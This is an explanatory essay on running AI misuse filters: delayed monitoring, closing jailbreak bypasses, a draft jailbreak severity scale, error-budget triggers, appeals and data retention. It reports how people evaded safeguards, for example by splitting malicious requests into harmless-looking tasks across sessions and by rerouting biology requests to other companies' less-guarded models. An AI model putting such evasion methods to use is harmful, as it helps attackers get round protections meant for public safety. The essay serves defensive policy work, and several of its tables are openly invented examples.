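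Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives an example of what a live check can overlook. An Iranian group used Claude to build tools for spying on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the group split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks over several sessions.

A delayed check can't take back an answer already given, so it helps most when the harm requires many exchanges. In the earlier invented example, someone used a bypass 40 times a day for ten days. Stopping it after one day would have prevented 360 of the 400 misses. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, which leaves plenty of time to intervene. In another, a user drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, before a daily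 check would have run.

### An investigation that began with a block

A filter's correct blocks can also lead to an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus, which means altering the virus to give it new or enhanced properties. Such research can help develop vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

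Anthropic investigated the request even though it had evidence that the classifier had blocked every related exchange, because the combination of subject and institution worried its staff. The request involved a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform hid its users' locations and used a service that stored no conversations.

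Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities what it had found. The operator was back within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and it had changed the software to get around Anthropic's filter by sending biology requests to other companies' models with looser safeguards. One company's ban or filter can't prevent this, which is a good reason to share findings with competitors.

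The investigation didn't establish what the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases intended. Anthropic wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic withheld the names partly because of this uncertainty.

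Anthropic could ban the accounts without resolving the question, because evading its regional restrictions breaks its rules whatever the research is for. It gave that reason for bans in two other biology cases. The decision would be much harder if the scientist were doing similar work in a country that Anthropic serves. An operator could then restrict the account to a weaker model, ask about the research and let a specialist decide, since a ban would be a severe penalty for a suspicion.

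An institution's name is also weak evidence by itself. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An operator that banned everyone on such a list would mostly ban people who had done nothing dangerous.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its cybersecurity rules. Automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. This is a count of bans, so it doesn't show how many violators the company missed or how many bans were mistaken.

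### Closing a bypass

When someone reports a serious miss, staff first have to find out whether it was a chance error or a technique that works repeatedly. A single chance error may need no change to the filter beyond adding the example to its training data. For a repeatable technique, the operator could proceed as follows:

1. Reproduce the technique, test variants of it and judge how dangerous the results are.
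2. Add a temporary rule that blocks it, or send the affected subject to a weaker model.
3. Search stored exchanges for earlier uses and investigate the accounts involved.
4. Retrain the classifier, then test it on the new technique, older attacks and ordinary traffic.
5. Remove the temporary rule once the new classifier has passed.

Staff should take the second step before the fourth because retraining may take days or weeks. A classifier trained in a hurry may also flag more ordinary work, as Anthropic's June 2026 fix for Fable 5 did.

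Withdrawing the model is a last resort that makes sense if a bypass gives many people serious help and no narrower measure stops it. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because it couldn't check users' nationality, but a developer facing a dangerous bypass might often be able to withdraw one subject or restrict it to verified users. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, lists similar responses: a patch, a broader correction of the safeguards, access by verified identity, and a complete cutoff for the public.

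### Rating how serious a bypass is

A developer needs to judge severity to choose among these responses, and the dispute over Fable 5 showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to do so. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with other companies as a common standard. The five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

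Raters score a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models?
- **Breadth:** on how many kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 whatever the other scores are. Raters may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak produces one exceptionally dangerous result, has no quick fix, or becomes worse when combined with another known weakness.

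Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, and a harmless example of database hacking taken from common tutorials rates CJS-0. A jailbreak's rating can also change over time. One that led a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, would have provided a high capability gain before the flaw became public in December 2021, but would provide none today because every scanner detects it.

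The draft explains how to score a jailbreak but not how a developer should respond to each level. Anthropic has described a response only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks. It said it would begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity, and that it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The next table uses invented responses and deadlines to show how an operator might complete the scale.

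| Level | Immediate response | Deadline for a tested fix |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Record the report | None |
| CJS-1 | Add examples to the next scheduled retraining | 90 days |
| CJS-2 | Search stored exchanges for earlier uses | 14 days |
| CJS-3 | Add a temporary block within 24 hours | 7 days |
| CJS-4 | Add a temporary block at once and withdraw the affected capability if the block fails | Before the capability returns |

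When the scores are added, a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else gets the same total as one that scores 1 on all four questions, even though the first could give an expert attacker something unavailable elsewhere. Raters can correct this by raising the level, but then the result depends on their judgment. Discoverability can also change suddenly if someone publishes a secret technique, and staff would then have to rate open cases again.

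Because capability gain is measured against other models, a jailbreak of one model provides little gain if several companies release models that can do the same dangerous thing, and each company can report a low rating. These ratings are reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since fixing one would barely slow an attacker, but they are less reasonable as a measure of how much danger the models create together.

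CNAS published its own proposal on June 26, before the draft appeared. Three of its four criteria are similar to Anthropic's: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the content is, and how widely available the technique is. The fourth is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for one reply, a longer conversation or an AI agent's extended task. Anthropic's scale has no separate score for depth, though an agent that completes a whole attack is more useful to an attacker than a single reply.

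The larger disagreement is over who should do the rating. CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to reproduce and rate each jailbreak. A developer that rates failures of its own filter has an interest in low scores, and the rule against lowering a total doesn't stop it from giving low scores at the start. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a broader concern from John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University. After the September misuse report, he called it uncomfortable for AI companies to make "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". Government rating would address part of this concern, but the government's handling of Fable 5 suggests that officials need a tested procedure as much as companies do.

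### When the budget is spent

Under the reliability engineers' rule, new releases stop when a service has spent its error budget, and developers work on reliability until the service recovers. This suits websites because new releases cause many of their failures. The rule needs two changes to suit a filter.

Freezing releases may not stop the errors, because attackers can find new misses in a filter that nobody has changed. Spending the miss budget therefore has to trigger some protective action as well as a freeze. The freeze must not delay repairs, so it should cover changes that increase the risk, such as a more capable model, new tools or a higher threshold, while letting engineers release fixes.

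The following invented policy uses the limits set earlier: 5,000 false positives a day, a 2% false positive rate for vetted biologists, and ten serious misses a quarter.

| Trigger | Action | What has to wait | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confirmed serious miss | Investigate within a day and close any repeatable technique | Nothing else | When staff have tested the fix |
| Five serious misses in a quarter | Double the number of seeded tests | Any loosening of the filter | When recall passes on fresh seeds |
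| Eleven serious misses in a quarter | Send the affected subjects to a weaker model | More capable models and new tools | When recall passes and staff have closed every known technique |
| 23 or more misses among 300 monthly seeds | Find which kinds of violation got through and tighten the filter for them | Any loosening of the filter | When recall passes on fresh seeds |
| More than 5,250 false positives a day, averaged over a week | Find the rules and users most affected, then retrain | New blocking rules, except to stop serious misses | After two weeks below the trigger |
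| More than 2% of vetted biologists' acceptable exchanges blocked in a month | Calibrate a separate threshold for them | New blocking rules for biology, with the same exception | After a month below 2% |

The trigger for daily false positives is 5% above the limit, so that ordinary variation doesn't set it off every few weeks. The trigger for serious misses counts only those that staff have confirmed, so it will usually go off late. The seeded tests partly make up for this because they can reveal a drop in recall before anyone reports a miss.

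Restrictions imposed after a filter spends its error budget should end only when evidence shows that the fault is gone. If they ended at the start of each quarter, when a website's error budget resets, a team could reach eleven serious misses in late September and release a more capable model behind the same filter on October 1.

### When the two limits conflict

The two kinds of trigger can require opposite changes to the threshold. If serious misses exceed their limit, the head of safeguards might lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. In the invented table of thresholds, this cuts misses from 5 a day to 1 but raises false positives from about 5,000 to 50,000, ten times their limit. If the head of product then raises the threshold to 0.8, false positives fall to 500 but misses rise to 20 a day, which would use up the quarter's allowance of 450 misses in about three weeks. A policy that adjusted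 the threshold automatically after each breach could keep switching between the two settings.

The invented policy avoids this because it never calls for a higher threshold to reduce false positives. Staff have to reduce them by rewriting rules, retraining the classifier or treating particular users separately. If that isn't possible, someone senior to both budget owners has to decide which limit to break and for how long, and record the reason. The limit on serious misses should normally take priority for biological weapons, but the limit on false positives could take priority for a category in which a single miss does little harm.

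Even then, lowering the threshold for everyone may be a poor response. At the usual rates, two weeks at a threshold of 0.3 would add about 630,000 false positives and prevent 56 misses. If the new misses all concern one subject, and a tenth of the extra false positives do too, tightening the filter only for that subject would add 63,000. The operator should also set an end date. Otherwise a temporary measure could remain for months because nobody wants responsibility for removing it.

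### Remedies for people wrongly blocked

A wrongly blocked user needs notice of the block, a way to challenge it and, if blocks keep happening, a way around them. In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice that the model has switched and a label showing which model answered. They can turn switching off. A block then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or choose another model.

A useful explanation for withholding content would include the category and whether the user's message, a stored memory or an attached file triggered the filter. A user could then remove an old lab report that keeps triggering a biology filter. But if the explanation included the exact phrase, attackers could learn what to change. An operator can reasonably give verified users more detail than anonymous ones.

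Anthropic provides a feedback button for reporting mistaken blocks and uses the reports to narrow its filters. An appeal would go further because someone would review the particular block and could reverse it. Users could fill in a short form saying what they were trying to do, whether the fallback answer was adequate and whether the same thing had happened before. Staff should record which reversals relied on information the user added in the appeal, since those don't count as filter errors.

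Some users are also billed for harmless requests that a filter blocks by mistake. Anthropic charges for certain requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development filters block before the model has written anything. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. Anthropic says its false positive rates are lowest in these categories. That limits how many users are wrongly charged, and refunding those who appeal successfully would keep the deterrent without leaving them to pay.

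Professionals who are blocked repeatedly need verified access more than they need appeals. In the earlier example, the filter wrongly blocked 20% of vetted biologists' acceptable exchanges. Reducing that to 2% would remove 1,800 false positives a day, which is more than a third of the whole service's daily limit, and would change the filter for only 0.1% of traffic.

Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work on its Opus models. In August, it said it had enrolled the first participants in a biology program, developed with the US government, for using Mythos-class models. Anthropic says its later Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

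The September report gives a strong argument for such programmes. In two cases involving toxins, researchers pursued work that could produce either medicines or poisons. Anthropic's classifier, designed mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, did little to stop them. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such work, and that the most advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only to trusted users.

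Verification can fail too. One account in the report served more than a dozen unrelated customers through a reseller, so checking the person who opens an account isn't enough if others can use it. A verified scientist may also have harmful aims. A programme that relies on employers or institutions will exclude some independent researchers and students, who then have to use the ordinary filter. Operators should keep monitoring verified accounts and accept evidence of legitimate work from people without a well-known employer.

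### What it costs to keep conversations

Delayed monitoring and investigations both depend on stored exchanges. Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 on June 9. The rule mainly affected businesses with zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic normally doesn't store their conversations, since it already retained consumers' conversations. According to Forrester, the rule overrode those agreements for the new models, and customers couldn't opt out. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

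With the same rule, the invented service would hold 300 million exchanges at any time, including about 150 misses, or two million exchanges for each violation the filter let through. A service can keep less. Under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which can show that an account triggers many flags. But without the exchanges, investigators can't tell whether the flags were right, search for a newly discovered bypass or check what the filter missed.

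Businesses objected to the data retention requirement because it made the models difficult to use with sensitive information (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). In September, Anthropic announced a replacement that it says it developed with more than 100 customers (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Customers will store the monitoring data in cloud systems they control. They can also hold the encryption keys and choose fully automated review, but will pay for the storage (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

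This arrangement reduces how much customers have to trust the developer with their data, but an investigation may depend on the customer's cooperation. That is reasonable for an established bank or hospital but would be much riskier for an unknown reseller, since the platform in the chikungunya case had used a zero-retention service to hide its users' requests. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention, so Anthropic has to rely more on its live filters for their traffic.
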